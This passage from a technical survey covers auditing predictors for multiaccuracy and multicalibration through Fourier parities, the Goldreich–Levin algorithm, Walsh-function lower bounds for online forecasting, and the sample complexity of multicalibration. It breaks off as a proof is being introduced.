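These parities cover every group that depends on at most three attributes, but the guarantee is fairly loose. If every parity has a bias below 0.02, then any group defined by particular values of three attributes also has a bias below 0.02. But that group contains only an eighth of the population, so the average residual within it could still be as large as 0.16.

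Checking longer parities takes little extra data but much more computation:

| Parities checked | Number | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attributes, at most three in each parity | 1,351 | 54,500 |
| 20 attributes, all parities | 1,048,576 | 88,000 |
| 50 attributes, at most three in each parity | 20,876 | 68,000 |
| 50 attributes, all parities | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 192,000 |

These figures are for one predicted value and the same accuracy of 0.02. When the search covers all parities, each additional attribute adds about 3,500 people to the sample and doubles the number of parities. The search is manageable for 20 attributes because a standard method, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, computes all million biases with about 20 million additions and subtractions. The method starts from a table with one total for each combination of attribute values, and for 50 attributes that table would have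 about 10¹⁵ entries.

The sample sizes apply only to the first search. After a repair, the auditor needs new data or a safeguard such as the private mechanism of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

### The Goldreich–Levin algorithm

In 1989, Goldreich and Levin published a method, originally for cryptography, that finds the large Fourier coefficients of a function f without checking every parity. It discards whole families of parities at once. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, describe it in terms of buckets of attribute sets:

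1. Put all 2^d sets of attributes in one bucket.
2. Take the next attribute and split each bucket into the sets that contain it and the sets that don't.
3. Estimate the *weight* of each new bucket, which is the sum of the squared coefficients of its sets.
4. Discard every bucket with a weight below γ².
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every remaining bucket holds a single set.

For example, let f = 0.3·x1·x3 + 0.1·x2 and γ = 0.2, so that the cutoff is 0.04:

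| Split on | Bucket | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Sets with x1 | 0.09 | Keep |
| x1 | Sets without x1 | 0.01 | Discard |
| x2 | Sets with x1 and x2 | 0 | Discard |
| x2 | Sets with x1 but not x2 | 0.09 | Keep |
| x3 | Only the set of x1 and x3 | 0.09 | Keep |
| x3 | Only the set of x1 | 0 | Discard |

The algorithm never discards a coefficient of size γ, because that coefficient alone gives its bucket a weight of at least γ². If f lies between −1 and 1, the weights at each stage add up to at most 1, so the algorithm keeps at most 1/γ² buckets per stage. With 50 attributes and γ = 0.2, it keeps at most 25 buckets per stage and examines at most 2,500 in total.

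The algorithm estimates a bucket's weight without knowing the coefficients in it. For example, suppose the bucket consists of the sets that contain x1 but not x2. The algorithm draws random values z for the remaining attributes, then draws x1 and x2 twice, independently, which gives two inputs that share z. It multiplies the value of f at each input by that input's x1, then multiplies the two results together. The average of this product over many draws estimates the bucket's weight.

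This works because, for fixed z, averaging f·x1 over x1 and x2 removes every term of f whose set is outside the bucket, leaving a function of z with exactly the bucket's coefficients. The product of two independent draws of f·x1 with the same z averages to the square of this function. By Parseval's identity, the average of that square over z is the sum of the bucket's squared coefficients.

Because the algorithm only estimates the weights, it needs a slightly lower cutoff, so the final list may include coefficients as small as γ/2. The running time is polynomial in the number of attributes and in 1/γ. *An algorithmic Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa theorem* (2026) describes the result as list decoding, because with high probability the algorithm returns a complete list of the parities that correlate with f. Akavia, Goldwasser and Safra extended the method to attributes with more than two values.

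Some simple patterns have no large coefficients for the algorithm to find. Suppose 20 attributes are divided into ten pairs, and h(x) is +1 if an even number of pairs have both attributes at −1, and −1 otherwise. Each pair contributes a factor (1 + x1 + x2 − x1·x2)/2, so each of h's roughly one million coefficients is ±1/1,024. If the residual is 0.3·h(x), every prediction is wrong by 0.3, but no parity has a bias above 0.0003.

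This h is a *quadratic* pattern, meaning that when the attributes are written as bits, its sign depends on a quadratic polynomial of those bits modulo 2. Tulsiani and Wolf gave an algorithm that searches for such patterns using about d⁴ queries but 2^d time. *Marton's conjecture in polynomial time* (2026) reduces the time to a polynomial in d.

### Outcomes cannot be queried

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm needs the value of f at inputs it chooses. An auditor can usually query the predictor this way, by submitting invented loan applications. But the residual also depends on the outcome, and nobody can observe whether an invented applicant would repay.

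A random sample of real people is no substitute, because the algorithm compares inputs that agree on all the remaining attributes. Suppose there are 50 attributes and the algorithm has split on ten of them. A sample of a million people contains about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and each pair agrees on the other 40 attributes with probability 1/2⁴⁰, so the sample contains fewer than one usable pair on average.

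The algorithm does work when a computer program produces the outcomes, for example when the predictor is a cheap substitute for a slow simulation.

### Noisy parities

There is probably no better algorithm for random samples either. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under uniform inputs, making a predictor multiaccurate to within 0.1 on all parities is at least as hard as *learning parities with noise*. In this problem, the task is to find a secret set S of attributes from random examples, where the outcome is 1 with probability 0.9 when χ_S(x) = +1 and with probability 0.1 when χ_S(x) = −1.

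Without the noise, each example would be a linear equation modulo 2, and solving the equations would give S. With noise, no polynomial-time method is known, and cryptographers generally assume that none exists. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 470 examples are enough to identify S among all subsets of the 50 attributes with 95% confidence, but this requires checking up to 2⁵⁰ subsets.

The proof uses the fact that one can query a predictor even when one can't query the outcomes. In a slightly modified form, it runs as follows:

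1. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.4·χ_S(x), so its coefficient on S is 0.4.
2. Suppose a fast method produces a predictor p whose weighted error is at most 0.1 on the whole population and on every group of the form χ_T(x) = +1. Each parity is twice such a group's indicator minus 1, so the coefficients of p\* and p on S differ by at most 0.3. The coefficient of p on S is therefore at least 0.1.
3. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on p. It returns a short list of sets that includes S.
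4. Compare each listed parity with a few hundred new examples. χ_S matches the outcome 90% of the time, and every other parity matches it 50% of the time.

A fast method for multiaccuracy on all parities would therefore find S quickly. The same is true of multicalibration, which is a stronger requirement.

The published proof uses only the single parity that best fits p, rather than checking the whole list, and bounds its error rate by 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.4. Counting all the losses gives a bound of 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is no better than chance, so the final check in step 4 is needed when the tolerance is exactly 0.1.

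The result concerns parities of many attributes, so it doesn't hinder an auditor who has only 20 attributes, or who only wants to protect groups defined by three attributes at a time. But it rules out a general method for finding failures on all groups by searching efficiently over all parities.

### Help from an untrusted searcher

Someone with better access to the outcomes could do the search and report the result. An auditor can easily check whether a reported parity has a large bias, since estimating one bias to within 0.02 takes a sample of about 18,000 people. Checking that the report hasn't left out other parities with large biases is harder.

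*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for functions that assign each input a fixed value of 0 or 1. A *prover*, who may lie, can query the function anywhere, while a *verifier* sees only random examples. After they exchange messages, the verifier either rejects or obtains a list that, with high probability, includes every coefficient of size at least γ. The verifier's sample size is polynomial in 1/γ and doesn't depend on the number of attributes, whereas in an earlier protocol by Goldwasser and others it grew with that number.

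The protocol builds on a method that estimates the sizes of the largest coefficients without identifying the parities they belong to. The verifier then knows what sizes to expect, so a prover can't leave out a large coefficient unnoticed. The method needs queries, but a second step replaces the verifier's queries with random examples and answers from the prover.

An honest prover still has to query outcomes for invented applicants, which no bank can do. Real outcomes are also uncertain even given everything in an applicant's file. *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* (Caro, Hinsche and colleagues, 2023) allows for this uncertainty. The verifier is an ordinary computer with random examples, and the prover is a quantum computer that receives the data as quantum states. The protocol works only for a restricted class of populations, and the paper shows that extending the class much further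 would make verification considerably less efficient. Loan records don't come as quantum states, so for now the result is of theoretical interest.

### Auditing a model's outputs alone

The *Active Fourier Auditor*, which Ajarra and colleagues built on the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, does not use outcomes, so it avoids the problem with them. It queries a classifier and estimates three properties of its decisions: how often they change when the inputs are slightly altered, whether similar people receive the same decision, and *statistical parity*, the difference in acceptance rates between two groups.

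None of these measures calibration. If two populations have the same attributes and the same classifier but different outcomes, the auditor receives identical data from both, although the classifier may be right in one and wrong in the other. The paper uses the word "multicalibration" for the largest statistical parity gap over several classes, but that gap doesn't involve outcomes either.

The tool estimated statistical parity more accurately than uniform sampling did in all nine tests, which covered three types of model on each of three datasets. For logistic regression, the average error fell from 0.077 to 0.006 on the COMPAS data and from 0.254 to 0.220 on data about drug use.

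These results are hard to interpret because the paper's general formula for statistical parity, which uses the squared coefficients of every set containing the sensitive attribute, is wrong in some simple cases. For example, when all combinations of attributes are equally common (the uniform distribution), a model that accepts people with x1·x2 = +1 accepts half of the people at each value of the sensitive attribute x1. The gap is therefore zero, but the formula gives about 2.4, which is impossible for a difference between two rates. For the uniform distribution, the paper also gives a correct and much simpler formula, in which the gap is the absolute value of the coefficient on the sensitive attribute. An auditor can estimate that coefficient from a random sample without any search.

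### Regressing the errors

A different way to avoid the search is to fit all the errors at once. Long, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Multiaccuracy*, use a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two people are. Their method estimates the residual at x by averaging the observed residuals of a sample, with more weight on people similar to x:

c(x) = average over the sample of k(x, x′)·(y′ − p(x′)).

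Up to a constant, this is the function most correlated with the residuals among all functions of a given size in the kernel's family, so the method doesn't need to search for it. The method adds a multiple of c(x) to each prediction, which amounts to subtracting the estimated error, and clips the result. A validation sample determines the multiple.

Long and colleagues explain the method in terms of distances between probability distributions and give it no Fourier reading. But one is easy to derive when every attribute is ±1. Their experiments use the kernel exp(−a·‖x − x′‖²), which is a product with one factor per attribute. The factor is 1 if the two people agree on the attribute and e^(−4a) if they don't, so it is proportional to 1 + t·x_i·x_i′, with t = (1 − e^(−4a))/(1 + e^(−4a)). Multiplying out the product gives

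k(x, x′) = constant × Σ_S t^|S|·χ_S(x)·χ_S(x′),

where |S| is the number of attributes in S. Substituting this into the formula for c(x) gives

c(x) = constant × Σ_S t^|S|·b_S·χ_S(x),

where b_S is the bias of the parity χ_S in the sample, without separating level sets. The method therefore corrects every parity at once, but the correction shrinks by a factor of t, which is below 1, for each additional attribute in the parity.

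Suppose t = 0.3, the population is uniform and the overall average is already right. A step large enough to remove all single-attribute biases removes only 30% of each two-attribute bias and 9% of each three-attribute bias, so one step is generally not enough with this kernel, as Long and colleagues observe. They also say one step is enough with a linear kernel, which contains only single attributes with equal weights. That is true for uncorrelated ±1 attributes, but correlated attributes generally need more steps.

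The kernel method is thus a gradual version of checking only short parities, and it doesn't avoid the problem of noisy parities. With t = 0.3, a parity of ten attributes has weight of about six millionths, so chance errors in the short parities easily outweigh its contribution.

Most errors in real data may be of the simpler kind. On eight tasks with US census data, a single correction usually brought the error below the target of 0.01 without noticeably worsening the models' ability to rank people. The comparison with other methods is less informative, because the measure of error used the same family of functions as the correction. Long and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and claim no guarantee for multicalibration.

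## Walsh groups that force predictions close to the truth

A predictor can pass every parity test and still be wrong about everyone, as in the example where coin tosses set the true probabilities. Passing is much stronger evidence of accuracy when the true probabilities lie in order along a grid. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, from January 2026, builds a small family of groups from parities of the binary digits of a grid position. On these groups, a predictor can have low multicalibration error only if its predictions are close to the truth. The paper uses this to prove that multicalibration is harder than ordinary calibration when forecasts are made one at a time.

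### Forecasting one round at a time

In each of the T rounds of *online* prediction, the forecaster sees a context x_t, such as the day's weather measurements, and announces a forecast p_t between 0 and 1, which it may randomize. Then it learns the outcome y_t. The data need not come from a fixed population, and the outcomes may follow any pattern, including one an adversary designed to defeat the forecaster. In this section, groups depend only on the context, so the forecaster knows which groups a round belongs to before forecasting.

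The multicalibration error is the same sum over predicted values as before, except that it adds up rounds instead of averaging over a population:

MC_T = max over g in G of Σ_v |Σ_{t: p_t = v} g(x_t)·(y_t − v)|.

Dividing by T gives the error per round, so the forecasts become well calibrated over time if MC_T grows more slowly than T.

A forecaster who knows the true average outcome in each round can make *honest* forecasts, which state that average. But if the average is different every time, no forecast repeats, chance errors never cancel, and the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Rounding each forecast to the nearest multiple of 1/m makes forecasts repeat and adds at most T/m to the error. Each of the roughly m values is then used about T/m times, so chance errors add up to about √(T/m) at each value and √(mT) in total. The rounding error and the chance error are equal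 at m = T^(1/3), where both are T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means 100 values, with each source contributing an error of about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. An argument from game theory extends this rate, up to logarithmic factors, to forecasters who don't know the averages.

Forecasts that deliberately differ from the true average can have a lower calibration error than honest ones. Suppose that over all the rounds with a forecast of 0.5, the outcomes have added up to 3 more than the forecasts. If the true average in the next round is 0.4, forecasting 0.5 again lowers this excess by 0.1 on average. In 2025, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues used such cancellations to bring the error for ordinary calibration below T^(2/3), to T^(2/3 − c) for some very small constant c.

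Proving that multicalibration is harder requires groups on which such tricks increase the calibration error. If groups may depend on the forecast as well as the context, three are enough to directly detect predictions that differ from the truth. Groups that depend only on the context can't do this, so the proof for them needs a Fourier expansion.

### A grid that reveals the truth

Let m be the largest power of 2 that is at most T^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds. The contexts are m evenly spaced numbers from 1/4 to 3/4, and the rounds cycle through them in order. In a round with context x, a fair coin flip determines whether the outcome is x + 1/4 or x − 1/4. Outcomes are therefore numbers between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1, and their average given the context is x. For a million rounds, m is 64 and each context comes up 15,625 times.

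The forecaster knows the truth in every round, so its only difficulty is the coin tosses. If it forecasts the truth, it uses 64 values, and at each one the coin tosses leave an excess or shortfall of about 25 on average, for a total error of about 1,600. Using fewer values would let more of the coin tosses cancel but would also move the forecasts away from the truth.

The groups come from *Walsh functions*. Number the grid positions from 0 to m − 1 and write each number in binary. A Walsh function is a parity of some of these digits, with the digit 0 coded as +1 and the digit 1 as −1. For a grid of four positions:

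| Position | Binary | True mean | ψ₁ (last digit) | ψ₂ (first digit) | ψ₃ (both digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 3/12 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 01 | 5/12 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | 7/12 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 11 | 9/12 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The index of a Walsh function, written in binary, has a 1 for each digit that the function uses. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, so ψ₃ uses both digits. Every Walsh function except the constant ψ₀ splits the grid into two groups of equal size, the positions where it is +1 and those where it is −1. The full family consists of these groups and the group of all rounds, which makes 2m − 1 groups, or 127 when m = 64.

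Direct calculation shows how this family penalizes a forecaster that merges neighbouring grid points and forecasts the midpoint of each merged block. These are approximate expected values for a million rounds:

| Forecasts | Values used | Error on all rounds | Total distance from the truth | Error on the worst Walsh group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 64 | 1,600 | 0 | 800 |
| Merged in pairs | 32 | 1,130 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
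| Merged in eights | 8 | 560 | 15,900 | 7,900 |
| Always 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 127,000 | 63,500 |

Merging lowers the error on all rounds but raises the error on some Walsh group by more. For instance, when points are merged in pairs, the positions with last digit 0 form a Walsh group containing the lower point of every pair. Every forecast in this group is too high, so the errors don't cancel. Of these four forecasters, the honest one has the smallest multicalibration error.

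### Turning distance into a sum of biases

A proof has to cover every possible strategy, not just tidy merging. It starts from a simple identity. For a forecast v and a true mean x,

|v − x| = s_v(x)·(v − x),

where the *threshold sign* s_v(x) is +1 if x is at most v and −1 if x is above v. (The factor v − x is the residual with its sign reversed.) Along the grid, s_v is +1 up to some point and −1 from there on. If we can write it as a weighted sum of Walsh functions, the distance from the truth becomes a weighted sum of biases on Walsh functions, and multicalibration limits each of those biases.

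Take the four-position grid and a forecast of v = 4/12. Only the first true mean lies below it, so the threshold pattern is (+, −, −, −). As with any parity, each coefficient is the average of the pattern times the function:

- constant: (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −1/2
- ψ₁: (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2
- ψ₂: (1 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2
- ψ₃: (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1/2

So s_v = (−1 + ψ₁ + ψ₂ + ψ₃)/2. At position 0, s_v is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. At each other position, one of the three functions is +1 and two are −1, so s_v is (−1 − 1)/2 = −1.

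Now suppose the forecaster says 4/12 in every round. In twelfths, v − x is +1, −1, −3 and −5 at the four positions, so the average distance from the truth is 2.5. The average of v − x times the constant is −2, and the averages with ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃ are 1, 2 and 0. Combining these with the coefficients gives

−1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × (1 + 2 + 0) = 2.5,

which is the average distance again. The absolute values of the four coefficients add up to 2, so at least one of the biases must be 1.25 twelfths or more. A forecast this far from the truth can't avoid detection.

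### Why the coefficients stay small

This method is useful on a large grid only if the coefficients have a small total. The proof bounds the coefficients using *prefix sums*, the running totals of a Walsh function's values from the start of the grid.

Suppose the threshold sign is +1 at the first r positions and −1 at the rest. It then equals twice the indicator of the first r positions, minus 1. Every nonconstant Walsh function ψ_j sums to zero over the grid, so the −1 doesn't affect its coefficient, which is 2/m times the sum of ψ_j over the first r positions.

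If the index j ends in exactly d zeros in binary, ψ_j does not depend on the last d digits of the position, so it is constant on blocks of 2^d positions. It depends on the next digit, so the two blocks in each pair have opposite signs and cancel. The running total therefore never exceeds 2^d in absolute value, and the coefficient is at most 2^(d+1)/m.

There are m/2^(d+1) indices that end in exactly d zeros, so the absolute values of their coefficients sum to at most 1. Since d ranges from 0 to log₂ m − 1, the non-constant coefficients have a total absolute value of at most log₂ m. The constant function's coefficient is at most 1. For m = 64, 32 functions have coefficients of at most 1/32, 16 have coefficients of at most 1/16, and so on up to a single function with a coefficient of at most 1, for a total of at most 6.

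A threshold sign on a grid of m positions has a spectral norm of at most 1 + log₂ m, which is 21 for a grid of 1,048,576 positions. The coin-toss example had the same number of attribute combinations, but its pattern of underestimates and overestimates was random and had a spectral norm of about 800. Small parity biases therefore guarantee accuracy on the grid but not in the coin-toss example.

The order of the grid is essential. On a grid whose positions have 51 binary digits, the group of positions below any cutoff has a spectral norm of at most 26.5. By contrast, the group defined by having "at least 26 of 51 attributes", which is a cutoff on a count, has a spectral norm in the millions.

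### Keeping only a few Walsh functions

The full family has about 2T^(1/3) groups, but the proof needs far fewer when T is very large. It picks Walsh functions at random, each with probability proportional to its largest coefficient over all thresholds. With suitable rescaling, each pick gives a rough estimate of the non-constant part of the threshold sign. The estimate is correct on average and never exceeds log₂ m in absolute value.

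By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of on the order of log³ m picks has a positive chance of being within 1/2 of the correct sign at every position and for every threshold at once. Some set of that size therefore achieves this accuracy, and its coefficients still have a total absolute value of at most log₂ m.

Approximating the sign of v − x to within 1/2 is enough. The approximation is then at least 1/2 where the true sign is +1 and at most −1/2 where it is −1, so multiplying it by v − x gives at least |v − x|/2.

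A family of groups whose size doesn't grow with T can't separate multicalibration from calibration. A forecaster can divide the rounds into cells with identical group memberships and run a separate ordinary calibration algorithm in each cell, which changes the error only by a constant factor. Random sampling shows that a family of about log³ T groups is already hard. The case where the number of groups grows more slowly than that is open.

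With an accuracy of 1/2, the Hoeffding argument requires about 8·(log₂ m)²·ln(2m(m + 1)) picks. This is a saving over m only from m = 65,536 onwards, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ rounds, so for any realistic number of rounds one might as well use the full family.

### Small error means accurate forecasts

Let A be the total distance between the forecasts and the true means, Σ|p_t − x_t|, and let M be the expected multicalibration error. Each distance equals a threshold sign times p_t − x_t. Replacing the true mean x_t with the outcome y_t in this product doesn't change the expected total, because the forecaster chooses p_t before the coin toss.

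Next, it expands the threshold signs and collects the terms for each Walsh function. A Walsh function is the difference between the indicators of its two groups, so its expected error is at most 2M. The group of all rounds has an expected error of at most M. With the full family, this gives

E[A] ≤ (1 + 2·log₂ m)·M,

and the sampled family gives twice this bound. For m = 64, the bound from the full family is 13M. A forecaster with an expected error of 0.001 per round is therefore within 0.013 of the true mean on average.

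Different forecasts require different threshold signs, and so different coefficients. The argument still works because the multicalibration error takes the absolute bias at each forecast separately, and the bound of log₂ m holds even if we use each Walsh function's largest coefficient over all thresholds.

Multiaccuracy wouldn't be enough to force predictions close to the truth. A forecaster could predict 1 with probability x_t and 0 otherwise. Its average forecast would be right in every context, so over many rounds it would be nearly multiaccurate on every group. But each forecast would be at least 1/4 away from the truth.

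### Noise that no strategy can hide

It remains to show that forecasts close to the truth have a large error of their own. For the group of all rounds, the error is at least

Σ_v |Σ_{t: p_t = v} (y_t − x_t)| − A.

The first term is the noise from the coin tosses, summed separately for each forecast value. If a forecaster has a small multicalibration error, then A is small, so the noise term must also be small.

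Staying close to the truth forces it to use many values. If it uses one value in n rounds, the true means in those rounds can't all be close to that value, because the grid spreads the means evenly. Ignoring the spacing of the grid, the distances add up to at least about n²/(8T). Writing n_v for the number of rounds with forecast v, the paper derives

E[Σ_v √n_v] ≥ T / (4·√(E[A] + T/m + 1)).

When E[A] is no larger than T/m, the right side is of order √(mT). Since m is about T^(1/3), this is of order T^(2/3).

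If the forecaster decided in advance which value to use in each round, the noise at value v would typically be about √n_v/4, and the total noise would be of order T^(2/3). But the forecaster chooses each value after seeing earlier outcomes, and it could try to sort rounds into values so that the noise cancels.

This hardly helps because of how the running total of the noise at each value changes. If the total is zero, the next coin toss moves it to +1/4 or −1/4, so its absolute value rises by 1/4. If the total isn't zero, the next toss is equally likely to raise or lower its absolute value by 1/4, so on average nothing changes. The expected noise is therefore exactly 1/4 times the expected number of rounds in which the forecaster uses a value whose running total is zero. A value it has never used also has a total of zero, so switching to a new value adds 1/4 as well.

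The forecaster benefits when such rounds are rare, but a running total of coin tosses keeps returning to zero. With probability 1/2, it returns after two rounds. The return can take very long, but the square root of the return time, cut off at T, averages only about log T. So the number of rounds starting from zero must be at least of order Σ_v √n_v divided by log T, and clever sorting can reduce the expected noise by at most a logarithmic factor.

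Putting the pieces together, every forecaster has an expected multicalibration error of at least a constant times

T^(2/3)/log²(T + 1).

Known algorithms achieve T^(2/3), up to logarithms, for any family whose size is polynomial in T, so the exponent 2/3 is the best possible. Ordinary calibration allows a slightly smaller exponent, so online multicalibration is strictly harder. The theorem describes growth rates and gives little information about any particular number of rounds. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, but dividing by the squared logarithm leaves about 52, which must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant.

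This construction is a worst case, not a finding about demographic groups. The theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate for every family of this size, but a better rate may well be possible for the groups and sequences a forecaster meets in practice.

### Easier sequences

*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, May 2026) gives an algorithm that does better on easier sequences without advance information that they are easy. The algorithm starts with a single interval from 0 to 1 and forecasts its midpoint. Over time, it splits intervals in half and chooses at random among the midpoints, with probabilities that depend on past errors.

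The algorithm splits an interval of width w after using it about L/w² times, where L = ln(eTk) for T rounds and k groups. After n uses, the interval's width can contribute an error of about n·w, and noise can contribute about √(n·L). These are equal at n = L/w², so the algorithm splits an interval only once its width becomes the main source of error. With a million rounds and 100 groups, L is about 19. The first split comes after about 20 rounds, and each half splits after about 78 uses of its own.

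Without groups, if the average outcome never changes, the error is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the average is constant on each of J stretches of time, the error is of order √(JT). The algorithm's error is never worse than T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

With groups, the true mean may change in every round as long as the context predicts it. Suppose the mean is a function of the context that takes K values, and that a weighted sum of group indicators can approximate each of its threshold signs, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most B. Huang and colleagues prove that the error is then of order √(BKT), up to logarithmic factors. This holds because an interval far from all K values builds up a bias that is detectable on some group, so the algorithm soon stops using the interval and never needs to split it further.

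One of the paper's examples has four levels of risk: routine, elevated, high and critical. If the family contains the group of everyone and the groups "elevated or worse", "high or worse" and "critical", then each threshold sign is ±1 or ±(2g − 1) for one of these groups g. That gives B = 3 and K = 4. For a million rounds, √(BKT) is about 3,500, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms.

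The Walsh groups show that this guarantee can't be improved much. Huang and colleagues use the same grid but let m be any power of 2 from 2 up to T^(1/3). The true means take m values, and the threshold expansion keeps B to about log m, so their algorithm has an error of order √(mT), up to logarithms. By tracking m through the January proof, they find that every forecaster has an error of at least √(mT), up to logarithms. For a million rounds, √(mT) rises from 2,000 at m = 4 to 8,000 at m = 64. The context reveals every true mean, so the difficulty comes from the number of distinct means.

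Representing thresholds efficiently therefore lets the groups detect forecasts that deviate from the truth, which the lower bound requires, and also lets an algorithm discard bad forecasts quickly. In October 2026, *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* gave upper and lower bounds for the case where each forecast is a list of probabilities for several classes.

### Predicting several statistics together

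The threshold expansion also works on an ordinary random sample. In August 2026, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* used it to find how much data it takes to predict k related statistics at once. A hospital planning its beds might predict a patient's average length of stay, the variance around that average, and the skewness, which measures how far the distribution leans towards occasional very long stays. Each statistic is defined relative to the ones before it, and a slice is the group of people who receive the same predictions for all k statistics.

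The hard case has Q^k equally common contexts, arranged in a grid with k dimensions and Q positions along each. Each context has its own values of the k statistics. A hidden sign for each context moves the last statistic up or down by an amount of order 1/Q. The groups are the whole population and the Walsh groups along each dimension, and there are again only on the order of log³ Q of them.

The proof that a small multicalibration error implies accurate predictions takes the statistics in order. The true value of the first statistic depends only on the position along the first dimension, so the sign of its error is a threshold sign, and the expansion applies directly. An error in the mean distorts the apparent error in the variance, but only in proportion to the size of the error in the mean. Once the first error is shown to be small, the same argument works for the second statistic, and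 then for each later one.

The last statistic needs an extra step, because near the true value the sign of the error depends on the hidden shift. The proof uses a two-sided threshold that is +1 on one side of a narrow band, −1 on the other and 0 inside it. This is the average of two ordinary thresholds, so the same Walsh functions can approximate it. For predictions inside the band whose other statistics are also nearly right, the proof needs only the whole population as a group. Predictions that are nearly right for one context don't overlap with those for another, so errors in different contexts can't cancel.

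The average distance between the predictions and the true statistics is therefore at most a constant times log Q times the multicalibration error. If this distance is well below 1/Q, the predictions reveal nearly all the hidden signs. Detecting a shift of size 1/Q takes about Q² observations, and there are Q^k contexts, so the sample must contain about Q^(k+2) people. For a multicalibration error of ε, the proof can take Q to be about 1/ε, up to a logarithm, which gives a sample size of order

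1/ε^(k+2),

again up to logarithms. The paper also gives a learning algorithm that needs only about this much data when the number of groups is polynomial in 1/ε.

The result assumes that the statistics behave regularly. In particular, a wrong prediction must produce a bias at least proportional to its error, and distributions with nearly equal statistics must be hard to tell apart. The paper verifies its conditions for three combinations:

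| Statistics | k | Order of the sample size | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and mean absolute deviation | 2 | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as much data |
| A quantile and the average outcome beyond it | 2 | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as much data |
| Mean, variance and skewness | 3 | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times as much data |

For the hospital, adding skewness to the mean and variance multiplies the order of the worst-case sample size by 1/ε, which is 10 when ε = 0.1.

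## How much data multicalibration needs

Multicalibration for the average outcome takes a fixed random sample of about 1/ε³ people, where ε is the largest summed multicalibration error allowed. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, from April 2026, proves that this many people are both necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, to meet that limit with probability at least 2/3 when the number of groups may grow as a fixed power of 1/ε. Plain calibration takes only about 1/ε² people, because the learner can estimate the overall average and predict it for everyone. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data for calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration.

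### How the upper bounds came down

Earlier papers measured the error in other ways, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts their results to the summed error. The 2017 algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs a sample of order log|G|/(α^(11/2)·γ^(3/2)), where α is the tolerance, γ is the minimum group size and |G| is the number of groups. A group that makes up less than γ of the population can't have a summed error above γ, so setting both α and γ to about ε covers groups of every size. The sample size is then of order 1/ε⁷, ignoring the log factor. In 2022, Gupta, Jung and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε⁴. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues' 2025 algorithm for online forecasting gives 1/ε³ when adapted to a fixed sample.

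| Algorithm | Order of the sample size | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1/ε⁷ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1/ε⁴ | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues | 1/ε³ | 10³ | 10⁶ |

These numbers ignore constants and logarithms, and they are proven bounds, so the algorithms may need far less data in practice. The conversion can also make a method look worse. LSBoost, for example, needs a sample of order 1/ρ⁵ to bring its squared error measure down to ρ. The summed error can then be as large as √ρ, so guaranteeing a summed error of ε requires ρ = ε², and the converted rate is 1/ε¹⁰.

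The improvement from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³ came from bounding the noise more carefully. Rounding predictions to K values adds an error of up to 1/(2K), so K has to be about 1/ε. The 2022 analysis bounds the error of every slice by about 1/√n for a sample of n people, which gives a total of K/√n. But smaller slices have less noise in their weighted error, so the total is at most about √(K/n), as in online forecasting. For a million people and 100 values, this lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.01.

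### Learning from a sample one person at a time

To use an online algorithm on a fixed sample, the learner goes through the sample in order. For each person, it forecasts the outcome, looks at the actual outcome and updates its forecasting rule. It saves the rule from every round. The final predictor picks one of the saved rules at random for each prediction.

This avoids the problem of reusing data, because the learner chooses each rule before it sees the next person. Each person is therefore a fair test of the current rule, and the average result over all rounds is close to the final predictor's true error.

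A group's summed error equals the largest signed sum of its K biases over all 2^K choices of signs. With |G| groups there are |G|·2^K such sums, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences bounds the worst sampling error by a constant times √((K + log|G|)/n). This bound grows slowly with the number of groups. With 100 predicted values, going from a thousand groups to a million raises it by about 4%.

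Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, prove an upper bound of order

1/ε³ + log|G|/ε²,

ignoring other logarithms. For ε = 0.01 and a million groups, the first term is 1,000,000 and the second about 138,000. The second term becomes the larger one only beyond about 10⁴³ groups.

### A hidden staircase

To prove that no algorithm can do better, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a population in which any predictor with a small multicalibration error reveals a long string of hidden bits. The population has m equally common positions along a line, where m is about 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. The learner knows the true probability at every odd position. At each even position, the true probability is either the same as at the position before or higher by a small step γ, of order 1/m, depending on a hidden bit. The probability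 at each odd position is 4γ higher than at the previous odd one, so it never decreases along the line.

The proof has three steps:

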